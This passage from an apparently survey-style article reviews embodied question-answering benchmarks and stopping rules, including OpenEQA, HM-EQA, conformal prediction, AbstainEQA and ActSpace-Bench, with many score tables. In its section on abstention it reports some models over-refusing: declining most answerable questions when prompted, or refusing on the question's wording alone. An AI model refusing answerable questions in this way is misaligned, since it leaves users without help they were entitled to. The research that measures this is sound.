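Researchers have tested newer models in the memory setting, which needs no navigation system. *Spatiotemporal Knowledge Graphs as Persistent Scene Memory for Embodied Question Answering* (Al Mdfaa, Lukina and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them with its own method, VL-KnG. The results below come from Wizwand's leaderboard page, *Embodied Question Answering on OpenEQA EM-EQA Episodes up to 32 frames*.

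| System | LLM-Match | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| People | 86.8% | Not listed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.8% | 10.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 74.1% | Not listed |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.8% | 6.8 |
| VL-KnG, best version | 55.2% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4V (2024) | 49.6% | Not listed |

GPT-4V trailed people by 37 points, and Gemini 3 Flash trails them by 10. More images can't explain the improvement, because GPT-4V received 50 per question and the newer models at most 32. GPT-4V's score comes from a sample of 500 questions and has a standard error of two points, so the comparison is approximate. Gemini 3 Flash is no longer Google's newest model, so the best current score is probably higher.

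VL-KnG trades accuracy for speed. A vision-language model goes through the video once, eight images at a time, and lists the objects it finds with their colours, materials and positions relative to one another. A language model then decides which entries describe the same object, so a chair seen at the start and again ten minutes later appears only once. To answer a question, VL-KnG looks up the relevant part of this list instead of the video. That takes under a second however long the video is, whereas a model that reads the images must process them again for every question.

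Al Mdfaa and colleagues call its accuracy competitive with that of frontier models across three benchmarks, but on OpenEQA it scores more than 20 points below Gemini 3 Flash. That loss might be acceptable for a robot that gets hundreds of questions about one long recording, but OpenEQA's recordings are short.

Selecting images to suit the question raised GPT-4o's score in the memory setting. It scored 48.1% with three images spaced evenly through the tour and 57.2% with about three that 3D-Mem had selected.

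Other researchers have taken OpenEQA's format to more specialised places. *BridgeEQA* (2026) has 2,200 questions based on professional inspection reports. They cover 200 scenes of real bridges, with an average of 48 images per scene. Vision-language models still fall well short on it, so a good score on homes and offices doesn't mean a model can inspect other structures.

### Finding a fact and keeping track

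That three well-chosen images go so far suggests that many OpenEQA questions need only one good view. "Is the microwave door propped open?" is a matter of finding the image with the microwave. Jacob Thompson, a master's student at Carnegie Mellon University, made this the basis of a classification in *Evaluating World Models in Embodied Question Answering* (2026). It sorts questions by the least demanding way of answering them:

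- **Selection:** finding the observation that contains the answer.
- **Clustering:** combining observations made near one another into an account of one area.
- **Propagation:** carrying information forward from one part of the experience to another.

In an invented example of propagation, a robot enters a building past a sign that reads "Floor 2", climbs one flight of stairs, and later passes a café. No single image answers the question "Which floor is the café on?" The robot has to start from 2, add one at the stairs, and remember the result until it reaches the café. If it later takes a lift down, it has to update the number again. The question "What colour is the café's door?" needs only one image from the same walk.

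Thompson found that prominent embodied question answering benchmarks mostly test selection from a single image. The finding is telling partly because Thompson's supervisor, Yonatan Bisk, co-wrote OpenEQA. It also fits OpenEQA's design, since a 30-second video of a room leaves little to keep track of.

Thompson's own benchmark, Campus-Bench, has three recordings, each several hours long and covering an area the size of a university campus. Each recording comes with selection and propagation questions, so a difference in performance between the two types can't be due to different places or video quality. A frontier model that accepts very long inputs did well on selection but very poorly on propagation.

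Thompson then had the same model build an external memory step by step, organised by place and level of detail, and work through it to answer. This greatly improved its answers to propagation questions, and it remained competitive on selection. Reorganising the model's notes should not have helped so much if the problem had been a failure to recognise things in the video. Thompson concludes that models struggle to maintain the state of a scene internally. The study used only three recordings, so the size of the gap could differ elsewhere, but the comparison within each recording is fair.

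The weakness shows up in artificial scenes as well as long recordings. In another part of the thesis, Thompson varied the number of objects in such scenes, how many looked alike, the length of the route and how far the view changed. Frontier models got much worse as these increased, while people stayed near perfect.

*REM* (2025) describes a benchmark of much the same design, with nearly 50,000 questions, such as "How many blue objects are there?", about more than 3,000 simulated routes. The camera turns in steps of 15 degrees, sometimes through a half-circle or more, so objects leave the view and come back. A model that sees a blue object, turns away and then sees a blue object again has to work out whether there are two or one. Each image is easy to describe on its own, but the correct count depends on how the camera moved between images.

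## When to stop looking and when to decline to answer

An agent that explores has to decide at every step whether it has seen enough. One sighting is enough to answer "yes" to "Is there a kettle?", but answering "no" requires a complete search. Suppose 80 homes in 100 have a kettle, which is equally likely to be in any of ten spots, and an agent checks nine spots without finding one. It would have found the kettle in 72 of the 80 homes, which leaves eight homes with a kettle in the tenth spot and 20 homes without one. The chance of a kettle is still 8 in 28, or about 29%.

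Most early agents learned when to stop from demonstrations or ran until they used up their steps. In *Explore until Confident*, Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024) treated stopping as a separate problem. 3D-Mem later outscored their agent, Explore-EQA, on OpenEQA.

### HM-EQA and a map of promising places

Ren and colleagues tested the agent on their own benchmark, HM-EQA, which has 500 multiple-choice questions about 267 HM3D scenes. GPT-4V used random views of each scene to write questions a homeowner might ask a robot. The researchers then removed questions that were too easy or that mentioned objects nobody could see. The remaining questions cover objects' location (26.0%), presence (21.6%), state (20.2%), type (16.2%) and number (16.0%). One example is "Did I leave my jacket on the bench near the front door?"

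Each step takes the robot up to three metres, and the step limit is three times the square root of the floor area in square metres. This allows 30 steps in a home of 100 square metres and 60 in a home of 400.

A vision-language model (VLM) has no map of where it has been, so Explore-EQA builds one from its depth camera. At each stop it does the following:

1. It marks three spots on the visible free floor with the letters A, B and C.
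2. It asks the VLM which letter to explore, given the question, and records the probability of each letter. This compares spots within one picture.
3. It asks whether any direction in the picture is worth exploring, and records the probability of "yes". This makes spots in different pictures comparable.
4. It combines the two probabilities into a value for each spot and stores the values on the map.
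5. It picks the next frontier at random, favouring frontiers that lie near high values or face them.

If the question is about a bedroom curtain, for instance, a door with a nightstand visible behind it gets a high value. Without step 3, the agent did well at first but later got stuck in unpromising areas.

When allowed to use the full step limit, the agent answered 58.4% of the questions correctly. Guessing would score about 35% if the existence and state questions all have two real options and the others have four. In most errors, the relevant object was in view but the VLM gave a wrong answer. Replacing the original VLM, Prismatic, with GPT-4V raised the agent's score to 73.9%.

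### Turning confidence into a stopping rule

Stopping when the VLM is confident is unreliable, because the VLM often gave a confident answer while the robot faced an empty wall. Asking it to score whether the current view was good enough to answer the question helped the agent ignore such views. However, this relevance score was also unreliable, since it stayed below 0.5 throughout most of the episodes in which the agent answered correctly.

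Ren and colleagues therefore used conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The user chooses an error rate, *ε*, and the method uses questions with known answers to decide how readily to rule an answer out. At each step, the evidence against an answer *y* is

evidence against *y* = relevance of the view × (1 − probability the VLM gives *y*)

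This is the paper's score with the sign reversed. An empty wall has low relevance, so it produces little evidence against anything, however confident the VLM is.

To set the threshold, the researchers run the agent on *N* calibration questions and record the strongest evidence against the correct answer at any step of each run. They sort these numbers and take the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. On a new question, the agent rules out an answer once the evidence against it exceeds the threshold, and stops when only one answer remains.

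In an invented example with *ε* = 0.2, nine calibration questions give the numbers 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.38, 0.45 and 0.70, in order. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth number, 0.45. The new question is "Where did I leave the black suitcase?"

| View | Relevance | Probability: bedroom / living room / storage room / dining room | Evidence against each | Answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
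| Empty wall | 0.1 | 0.05 / 0.85 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.02 / 0.10 / 0.10 | All four |
| Living and dining area, no suitcase | 0.5 | 0.45 / 0.04 / 0.45 / 0.06 | 0.28 / 0.48 / 0.28 / 0.47 | Bedroom, storage room |
| Suitcase beside a bed | 0.9 | 0.90 / 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.09 / 0.86 / 0.86 / 0.88 | Bedroom |

The agent stops at the third view and answers "bedroom". If it had used the VLM's confidence to decide when to stop, it would have stopped at the wall and answered "living room".

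If the new question comes from the same source as the nine calibration questions, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. The agent wrongly rules out the correct answer only if that number is among the two largest, so the error rate is 20%.

So the agent stops on a wrong answer in at most 20% of all episodes. This is a weaker guarantee than being right 80% of the time when it stops. If only 40 of 100 episodes ended with a single answer left, 20 of those 40 answers could be wrong. In the other 60, the agent would run out of steps with several answers left and give the one the VLM scores highest from the most relevant view, with no guarantee on the error rate.

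Ren and colleagues calibrated their agent on 300 HM-EQA questions and tested it on the other 200. To reach 58% accuracy, it used about 71% of the allowed steps, compared with 85% for a rule that used only the relevance score. On a real robot they set *ε* to 0.5, which guarantees only that the correct answer stays among the agent's candidates at least half the time. The agent and the relevance rule each answered four of six questions correctly, but the agent took fewer steps on two of them.

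A much smaller *ε* would help little with such a weak VLM. If the VLM often gives the correct answer a low probability even with the object in view, the threshold has to be very high, and the agent can rule out almost nothing. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds even for a poor model but doesn't ensure small answer sets.

### What the guarantee assumes

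The argument about ranks requires the calibration and test episodes to be exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally probable in any order. This assumption can fail in several ways.

The first problem is a change of buildings. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, applied conformal prediction to agents that follow route instructions. They measured the share of episodes in which the correct action stayed in the prediction set throughout. This share matched the target almost exactly when calibration and test episodes came from the same pool, but fell below it when the test buildings were absent from the calibration data. A household robot calibrated in a laboratory's model homes would face the same problem.

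Calibrating on single steps also fails, because each step depends on the ones before it and a guarantee for one step doesn't cover a whole episode. If a correct answer were kept at each step with 95% probability, independently of the other steps, it would remain after 20 steps only 36% of the time. Ren and colleagues avoid this by calibrating on the worst step of each episode, as do Feliren and colleagues.

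Changing how the agent looks at a scene also breaks the guarantee. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a VLM that checks claims about a photograph and can zoom in when unsure. Zooming can only raise a claim's score, so more false claims can pass a threshold calibrated without it. The error rate exceeded the limit on almost every test. Recalibrating on the scores after zooming restored the guarantee. An embodied agent with a new VLM or a new exploration strategy would need recalibrating for the same reason.

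### Newer stopping rules

Many later agents use simpler rules. The agent in *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answering* (2025) asks the VLM to rate its confidence on a lettered scale and stops at C or higher. *EfficientEQA* (2024) describes an agent that stops when one view stands out from everything else it has seen in the episode. In *Hierarchical Floorplan-Guided Vision-Language Exploration for Embodied Question Answering* (Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis, 2026), HFLEX-EQA stops when the VLM rates its confidence at 0.8 or more.

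Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis ran three agents, each with different VLMs, on 108 OpenEQA questions with answer choices added. One of the agents, GraphEQA, also relies on the VLM's own assessment of its confidence.

| Agent | With GPT-4o: accuracy, planning steps | With GPT-5.5: accuracy, planning steps |
|---|---|---|
| GraphEQA | 36.1%, 5.4 | 35.2%, 1.6 |
| Explore-EQA | 44.4%, 13.5 | 59.3%, 19.1 |
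| HFLEX-EQA | 52.8%, 12.3 | 75.0%, 4.0 |

With the newer VLM, GraphEQA stopped after fewer than two steps on average but was no more accurate, so agents with better models don't necessarily make better stopping decisions. However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rules, because the agents also explore differently and HFLEX-EQA receives a rough floor plan. Without the plan, HFLEX-EQA's accuracy with another VLM, Gemini 3.5 Pro, fell from 75.0% to 64.8%.

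On HM-EQA, *ASENA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.8% for an agent that writes its own control programs and uses only 22% of the step limit. A version that revised its notes and programs after practising on a pool of 398 HM-EQA questions reached 81.2%.

### Questions that have no answer

When Explore-EQA runs out of steps with several answers left, it could decline to answer. HM-EQA doesn't reward this, because every question has a correct option. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces AbstainEQA to test abstention, or declining to answer because the evidence is missing or the question is underspecified.

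Fifty people without expertise in the field watched videos of homes and other rooms and wrote questions for a robot. Annotators then tried to answer the 500 questions from the videos, and judged that 32.4% had missing or underspecified context. This share probably depends on the set-up, since the participants had only seen the places on video. People might ask different questions about their own homes, which they know better.

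The researchers sorted such questions into five categories. The table shows abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model or person declined to answer. The models were not told that they could decline.

| Category | Example | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability limitation (needs physical action) | What is inside the box in the living room? | 25.1% | 60.9% | 98.7% |
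| Referential underspecification (several things fit) | What is on the white cabinet? | 3.7% | 4.4% | 88.6% |
| Information unavailability | Who put the vase on the table? | 51.9% | 86.3% | 99.1% |
| False presupposition | What material is the teddy bear on the bed? (There is no teddy bear.) | 13.2% | 39.7% | 94.2% |
| Preference dependence | Is the painting on the wall beautiful? | 13.4% | 15.1% | 75.2% |
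| All | | 22.2% | 42.8% | 91.2% |

Of the six models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, at 1.0%. All six date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe the newest models.

Some of these questions are unanswerable only for some agents. An agent that can open the box can answer the first example, and IQA was designed around questions of that kind. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' example, an elderly person asks whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot should decline to answer if it has only a recording that doesn't include the bathroom, but if it can move, it should go and look.

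To build the benchmark, annotators watched OpenEQA's videos and wrote 1,636 questions that call for abstention, spread across the five categories. Wu and colleagues combined these with OpenEQA's 1,636 answerable questions. For example, "What is the white object on the wall above the TV?" has an answer (an air conditioner), while the question paired with it, "What is the object on the wall?", could refer to several things. For the active setting, annotators kept the target objects of the 184 questions that 3D-Mem had used, so that both questions in a pair lead to the same place. They also marked the images that show the answer or the reason there isn't one.

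### Telling models to decline, and training them to

In a test reported in the paper's supplement, Wu and colleagues told the models to decline if the evidence was insufficient. Recall rose sharply, from 1.0% to 86.5% for Claude. Much of the original failure therefore came from the models not knowing that they could decline. But they also declined questions that they could have answered. The last two columns below are calculated from the published recall and precision. The final column is an estimate of how often a model would correctly choose between answering and declining if 32.4% of questions were unanswerable, as in the survey.

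| Who answered | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Correct choice at the survey's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 86.5% | 56% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 19% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 11% | 83% |
| People | 92.0% | 6% | 94% |
| A model that never declines | 0% | 0% | 68% |

At that mix, Claude would have done better by never declining. Even when the models rightly declined, they sometimes gave the wrong reason. Human checkers accepted 83% of GPT-5's explanations and 67% of Claude's.

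Longer reasoning didn't help Qwen3-VL-32B, which declined 31.3% of unanswerable questions in its ordinary version and 21.7% in the version that reasons before answering. Wu and colleagues' most detailed prompt made the exploring agent from *Explore until Confident* decline 99.5% of unanswerable questions, but the agent also declined nearly all the answerable ones.

Fine-tuning on such questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in choosing between answering and declining from 59.6% to 86.5% by teaching it which wordings call for a refusal, such as questions beginning with "who". The model scored 85.9% with random images and 86.5% when trained on the text alone, and a simple classifier that counts words scored 85.9%. Asked about the brand of a monitor, the fine-tuned model declined even when the HP logo was clearly visible.

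In AbstainEQA, a model can infer the label from the question's wording alone, because the benchmark pairs two different questions about one place. PQB-EQA, the Minecraft benchmark, prevents this shortcut by pairing one question with two places.

*Semantic Flip* (2026) applies a similar idea to training. It creates unanswerable examples by rewriting the question or by erasing the object the question mentions from every image, then trains a small classifier on top of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to tell them from the originals. On 380 AbstainEQA questions, half of them unanswerable, the system declined 82% of the unanswerable ones and 48% of the answerable ones. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.711, against 0.675 for the best prompted model, which was over four times as large. Neither result is impressive, since declining every question would score 0.667.

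### When a guess is worth more than a refusal

A robot that declines too readily is not much use, and sometimes even an uncertain answer helps. If someone asks where their keys are, "probably on the hall table" is useful even if it is right only a third of the time, because a wrong guess means only a short walk. AbstainEQA's grading instructions count a hedged guess like this as an answer, so on an unanswerable question it fails, just as a confidently invented answer does.

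Whether guessing pays depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. An agent whose best answer is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is more than 0 only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
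| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

OpenEQA's LLM-Match corresponds to the first row, since a wrong answer scores no lower than a refusal. An agent should therefore always guess, as Majumdar and colleagues' systems in effect did.

The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on the harm it could do. A wrong answer about the keys deserves a small penalty, but telling an elderly person that a wet floor is dry could cause a fall. For agents that act as well as answer, *AgentAbstain* (2026) points out that many actions are irreversible, so a later correction doesn't undo the harm. Its scores therefore combine how well an agent acts and how well it abstains on paired tasks.

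Xu and colleagues tested the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B on a balanced set of claims about which objects are in a photograph, and found that it had to decline 82% of them to keep errors below 5%. Under a guaranteed error limit of 10%, letting the model zoom in on the image for doubtful claims raised the share it could assert from 23% to 32%.

An embodied agent can move to get a closer look, but it wastes steps if the question has no answer. When Wu and colleagues gave 3D-Mem unanswerable versions of its questions, it processed 51 images per question, compared with 36 for the answerable versions, and reached the target object 61% of the time, compared with 77%. It tended to search longer when the information was unavailable or needed physical action, and to stop early when it was unclear which object the question referred to.

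## Finding the evidence and reasoning over it

An agent can answer wrongly because it never found the evidence or because it misread it. Leaving aside lucky guesses, an agent that reaches the right view in 90% of homes but interprets it correctly only half the time scores 45%, the same as an agent that reaches it in half the homes and interprets it correctly 90% of the time. The first agent needs to interpret views better, while the second needs to find the right view more often.

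Researchers tell such agents apart by keeping the model and questions the same and changing only the evidence the model receives, as Hong and colleagues did with ESI-Bench.

| Evidence | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| None | Guessing from the question and general knowledge |
| Views from a random walk | What a model can answer after undirected wandering |
| Views the model chose | The whole task |
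| Views along an oracle route | Reasoning over the right evidence |

The gain from purposeful exploration is the model's own score minus its random-walk score. The loss from having to collect the evidence is its oracle score minus its own score.

### The route as a video

Cangea, Belilovsky and colleagues (2019) built *VideoNavQA*, an early benchmark that isolated reasoning by removing the search. They computed the shortest path between points in two different rooms of a House3D house and recorded the camera's view along it. A program listed the objects and rooms visible in each frame, then filled in question templates from that list, so the video always contained the evidence.

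The dataset has about 101,000 video-question pairs and 28 question types, compared with four in EQA v1. One type is about how many rooms have a certain kind of object, similar to the question about chairs that Das and colleagues praised but could not include in EmbodiedQA. The test used 7,587 questions in 56 houses the models had not seen.

| What the model received | All questions | Yes/no | Numbers | Other |
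|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only (best model) | 56.5% | 68.4% | 38.9% | 35.3% |
| Question and video (best model overall) | 64.5% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 49.2% |

The video added only eight points overall, partly because about two thirds of the questions had yes/no answers, which are easy to guess. Even with a near-ideal route, the best model got more than a third of the questions wrong, so better navigation alone would not have solved the task in 2019. All six designs that combined the question with the video scored between 62.3% and 64.5%. Cangea and colleagues reported no human score, so it isn't clear how many of the questions a person could answer from the videos.

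### Checking the answer against the last view

*Beyond the Destination* (2025) introduced EXPRESS-Bench, which lets the agent explore and then checks whether its answer fits what it saw. The researchers generated 777 shortest paths through scanned HM3D homes. GPT-4o-mini wrote questions about the last image on each path, and people removed questions with more than one possible answer. The benchmark has 2,044 questions, with an average path of 6.6 metres.

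A vision-language model grades each answer twice. The correctness grade *σ* runs from 1 to 5, as in OpenEQA. The grounding grade *δ* is 1 if the agent's final image shows the relevant object and the answer describes it accurately, 0.5 if the object is there but the description is wrong, and 0 if the object is absent. The score is

C = (1/*N*) Σ (*σ*ᵢ × *δ*ᵢ)/5 × 100%

In an invented example, the question is where the mug is, and the correct answer is "on the corner of the dining table".

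| Agent's final view | Answer | *σ* | *δ* | Credit without grounding | Credit with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The table, with the mug on it | On the corner of the table | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| The table, with the mug on it | On a chair | 2 | 0.5 | 40% | 20% |
| The hallway | On the corner of the table | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The published results include scores with and without the grounding grade:

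| System | Without grounding | With grounding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, question only | 59.2% | Not applicable |
| GPT-4o-mini, random images from the correct path | 58.4% | Not reported |
| Agent that explores at random | 62.8% | 37.0% |
| Fine-EQA, the researchers' own agent | 64.0% | 40.6% |
| People who watched the correct path | 84.0% | Not reported |

The grounding check widened Fine-EQA's lead over random exploration from only about one point to between three and four. It also cut each agent's score by more than a third, partly because the instructions told the answering model to guess when the image was insufficient and not to express uncertainty.

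The scores without grounding look high because the formula divides the grade by 5, so even the worst answer scores 20%. On OpenEQA's scale, where the lowest grade scores 0%, DeepSeek-V3's 59.2% would be about 49% and the human score about 80%.

The images from the correct path are not a good oracle either. GPT-4o-mini received about one image for every ten steps, chosen at random, but the questions were written from the last image. The selection would include that image only about one time in ten, though neighbouring images may show some of the same things. No condition in the experiment guaranteed that a model would see the last image.

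The grader judges grounding from the final image alone, so an agent that saw the mug and then turned away gets no credit. Read literally, the grading instructions also require a 0 whenever the object in question is missing from the image, which would penalise a correct "no" to "Is there a dressing mirror in the bedroom?"

The same kind of check shows that extra exploration can add little. *Prune-Then-Plan* (Frahm, Patel and colleagues, 2025) modifies 3D-Mem so that the vision-language model only rules out unpromising frontiers. The agent then walks to the nearest one left, which stops it from switching back and forth between distant options. On EXPRESS-Bench, the paper's measure of how much of the home the agent covered rose from 0.14 to 0.19, but the grounded score rose only from 37.8% to 39.5%. On OpenEQA, where the answers are farther away, the score rose from 29.2% to 34.3%.

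### One answering model, several explorers

Another approach is to keep the same answering model and change what chooses the view. *ScoutVLA* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for drones. In its benchmark, FG-EQA, the target is visible from the start, but from too far away or the wrong side. To read a lorry's number plate, for example, the drone may have to fly round to the back.

The researchers had the vision-language model Qwen3-VL answer from the final images of different pilots:

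| Who chose the view | Correct answers by Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the starting view) | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 6.4% |
| ScoutVLA, a model trained to steer the drone | 45.5% |

Qwen3-VL answered less accurately after flying the drone than it did from the starting view. When ScoutVLA flew the drone and Qwen3-VL still answered, accuracy rose by 36 points. When ScoutVLA also answered the questions, accuracy rose by another 27 points, to 72.7%. Some of that last gain may come from learned answer patterns, because ScoutVLA had trained on questions of this kind. The text-only models scored at most 6.6%, but they had not trained on such questions.

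### An agent that never arrived

*Answering Without Arriving* (November 2026) pairs the same questions with several kinds of evidence. Its 200 test episodes are set in automatically generated AI2-THOR houses. The agent must find an object, such as a sink, and then answer questions about what a camera would have seen on a reference route to it. One question asks whether the robot saw a sink before or after a houseplant. The 800 answers come from the simulator's records, and each question is stored with a list of the images meant to support its answer.

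The researchers call the series of conditions an evaluation ladder. Each condition below used the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 39.0% |
| Question, options and the name of the target's room | 45.4% |
| Question, options and images from its own exploration | 45.5% |
| Question, options and the listed images from a replay of the reference route | 57.4% |
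| Question, options and stored copies of the listed images | 58.5% |

Random guessing would score 33.0%. The exploring agent never reached the target in 200 episodes and moved only about a metre on average, but this was not apparent from its accuracy.

The set-up partly caused the failure. The agent chose each action from its current image alone, with no record of what it had already tried. An episode also ended if the agent took eight actions in a row without changing position, which happened in 172 episodes. Turning on the spot counted towards the eight, even though it gave the agent new views.

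The questions were also about the reference route rather than the agent's own, so "How many different rooms did the robot enter during its run?" has one correct answer even if the agent reached the sink through a different door. The researchers kept these questions because the score then reflects how the whole system performs.

The near-tie between exploring and not looking suggests that the images made no difference, but the results by type of question contradict this:

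| Type of question | No images | Own exploration | Replayed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which room something was in | 65.0% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| Whether something was visible | 57.5% | 40.7% | 71.4% |
| Which thing came into view first | 43.8% | 57.5% | 73.2% |
| Whether something went out of view | 36.3% | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| How many rooms the robot entered | 28.4% | 32.8% | 68.1% |

The agent's images lowered its accuracy by about 17 points or more on two question types and raised it by 14 and 25 points on two others, and the changes happened to cancel out. The model without images also received the name of the target's room, which the exploring model did not have when it answered. That may explain some of the image-free model's lead on questions about rooms.

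### Flaws in the ideal evidence

On questions about whether something went out of view, the replayed route scored 22 points lower than the agent's own exploration because of how the program chose the supporting images. For "Was a bed visible at some point but then gone from view later?", it listed the first and last images in which the bed appeared. The correct answer was "yes", but neither image showed the bed gone. Because the oracle's evidence was incomplete, its score was not an upper limit on these questions.

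On questions about the number of rooms, the evidence revealed too much. The number of images supplied was often the answer:

| Images supplied | Answer: 2 rooms | Answer: 3 rooms | Answer: 4 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 questions | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 16 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 | 24 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 21 |

A program that counted the images and gave that number would be right on 30 + 18 + 21 = 69 of the 116 questions, or 59.5%. Always answering "four" would score 39.7%. A program that used this table to give the most common answer in each row would get 6 + 30 + 24 + 21 = 81 questions right, or 69.8%, which is more than the model scored with the replayed images (68.1%). The model had not seen the table, so it must have done something else, but its score does not prove that it recognised any rooms.

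This leak makes good evidence look more valuable than it is. The model answered 104 more questions correctly with the stored images than after exploring, and 40 of those were about the number of rooms. Without the room-counting questions, the gap shrinks from 13 points to about nine (57.0% against 47.7%). Supplying the same number of images with every question would remove the leak.

The study's main limit is that it mainly tested one small model, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL-4B, and ran each condition once. Two other models scored about 55% with the stored images, so the answering results are not specific to Qwen3-VL-4B. The only other model that explored, the robotics model MomaGraph-R1, also reached no targets and gave usable answers to only 128 of the 800 questions. The experiment can't show whether a stronger model would find the evidence.

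### Twenty-three models in scanned rooms

Also in November 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on much stronger models in *Seeking in Space*. Their benchmark, ActSpace-Bench, has 994 questions about 72 scanned indoor scenes. The agent sees photographs from the scans, not computer renderings. Each move takes it to a nearby photograph, typically about 0.3 metres away or turned by 45 degrees.

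An episode has three to five questions, which the model receives at the start and answers together at the end. It can take up to 40 steps. The questions ask for:

- the distance between two objects
- which of several objects is nearest or farthest
- where something would be for a person standing at one object and facing another
- where something is relative to the agent's starting position
- a combination, such as the nearest of the objects on one side

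Distance estimates earn partial credit. An estimate that is 18% off, for example, earns 0.7 of a point.

The table covers the six proprietary models and the 962 questions whose evidence an agent could reach within 40 steps. The random walk took 40 steps, and the oracle followed the shortest route that showed all the evidence.

| Model | No images | Random walk | Own exploration | Oracle route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
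| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.1% | 70.1% | 74.0% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.1% | 61.8% | 68.7% | 89.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38.6% | 59.2% | 61.2% | 80.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44.2% | 61.4% | 55.1% | 86.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 39.0% | 55.6% | 45.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.9% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 67.5% |

GPT-6.1 Sol reasoned best when given ideal evidence, but Claude Opus 5.5 did best when it had to collect the evidence. All six models scored at least 11 points lower when they explored for themselves than when they were given ideal evidence.

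Random guessing scores 28.0% on the answerable questions, so the models gained 10 to 16 points without seeing anything. Liu and colleagues had discarded questions until a simple text classifier could do little better than chance, so the models were probably drawing on general knowledge of rooms and furniture. The models had to guess in this test, but when the researchers showed GPT-6.1 Terra only the starting photograph and let it decline, it answered 1.4% of the answerable questions.

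The human reference score is 82.5%, from experts who answered 196 questions using only the few photographs that contained the evidence. They did not have the camera positions that models received on the oracle route, and nobody measured how well people explore these scenes. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 83.1% on the same questions under matching conditions. People were almost perfect at judging which object was nearer (98.1%) but scored only 65.0% at estimating distances in metres, which lowered their average.

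Comparing the exploration and oracle conditions is most useful for the weaker models. Qwen3.8-27B and SenseNova-SI-1.1-2B, a small model trained for spatial reasoning, both scored 31.2% when they explored. On the oracle route, Qwen3.8-27B rose to 73.4% but SenseNova only to 31.9%. Better exploration would therefore help Qwen3.8-27B, which can use the evidence once it has it, but would barely help SenseNova. None of the seven models specialised in spatial or embodied reasoning gained more than a point over answering with no images.

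Individual episodes show both kinds of failure. Claude Haiku turned on the spot near the start, never faced the cabinet in the question and answered after 12 steps. In the same episode, Claude Sonnet turned left, saw the cabinet after one step, found the fireplace it needed for another question and answered correctly after six steps. GPT-6.1 Terra had a cutting board in view when it answered, but got its direction wrong. The board was behind and to the right of the starting position, but it appeared on the left of the latest photograph because the camera had turned round, and Terra answered "back-left".

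### What the random walk says about memory

Claude Opus beat a random walk by only four points, and three of the six models did worse than the random walk. The comparison is unfair to the exploring models, so it doesn't show that they explore no better than chance. An exploring model keeps only the starting photograph, the eight most recent ones and a written log of its movements, whereas a model in the random-walk condition sees every photograph from the walk at once.

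Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the random walks and showed the models only the starting photograph and the last eight.

| Model | Random walk, all photographs | Random walk, last eight | Own exploration | Lead over the walk with equal memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.8% | 43.2% | 68.7% | +25.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 61.4% | 37.8% | 55.1% | +17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.2% | 46.8% | 61.2% | +14.4 |
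| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.1% | 61.7% | 74.0% | +12.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55.6% | 43.2% | 45.2% | +2.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 54.0% | 46.5% | 40.3% | −6.2 |

With equal memory, four of the models clearly explored purposefully. Losing the older photographs lowered the random walk's score by 8 to 24 points. Haiku's two-point lead is too small to mean much, because its exploration score varied by about 2.5 points around the average of three runs.

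GPT-6.1 Terra shows most clearly how forgetting lowers a score. It scored 0.776 on questions when the evidence was still among its photographs and 0.258 when it had seen the evidence but lost it. It declined to answer 71.1% of the questions with lost evidence and did well on the rest. After each episode, the researchers also asked it where the objects were. It gave a position for 91.4% of the objects in its current photographs, but for only 14.6% of those it had seen earlier. Terra still had the movement log, but had not used it to keep track of the objects.

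Claude Opus dropped much less, from 0.872 to 0.832. The Claude models also stopped after a median of 11 to 17 steps, so they had fewer photographs to lose, while the GPT models usually walked until close to the limit.

The oracle condition also shows all its photographs at once. The 32-point gap between Terra's own exploration and the oracle route therefore reflects forgetting as well as poor searching.

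### How a model that never declines can lead

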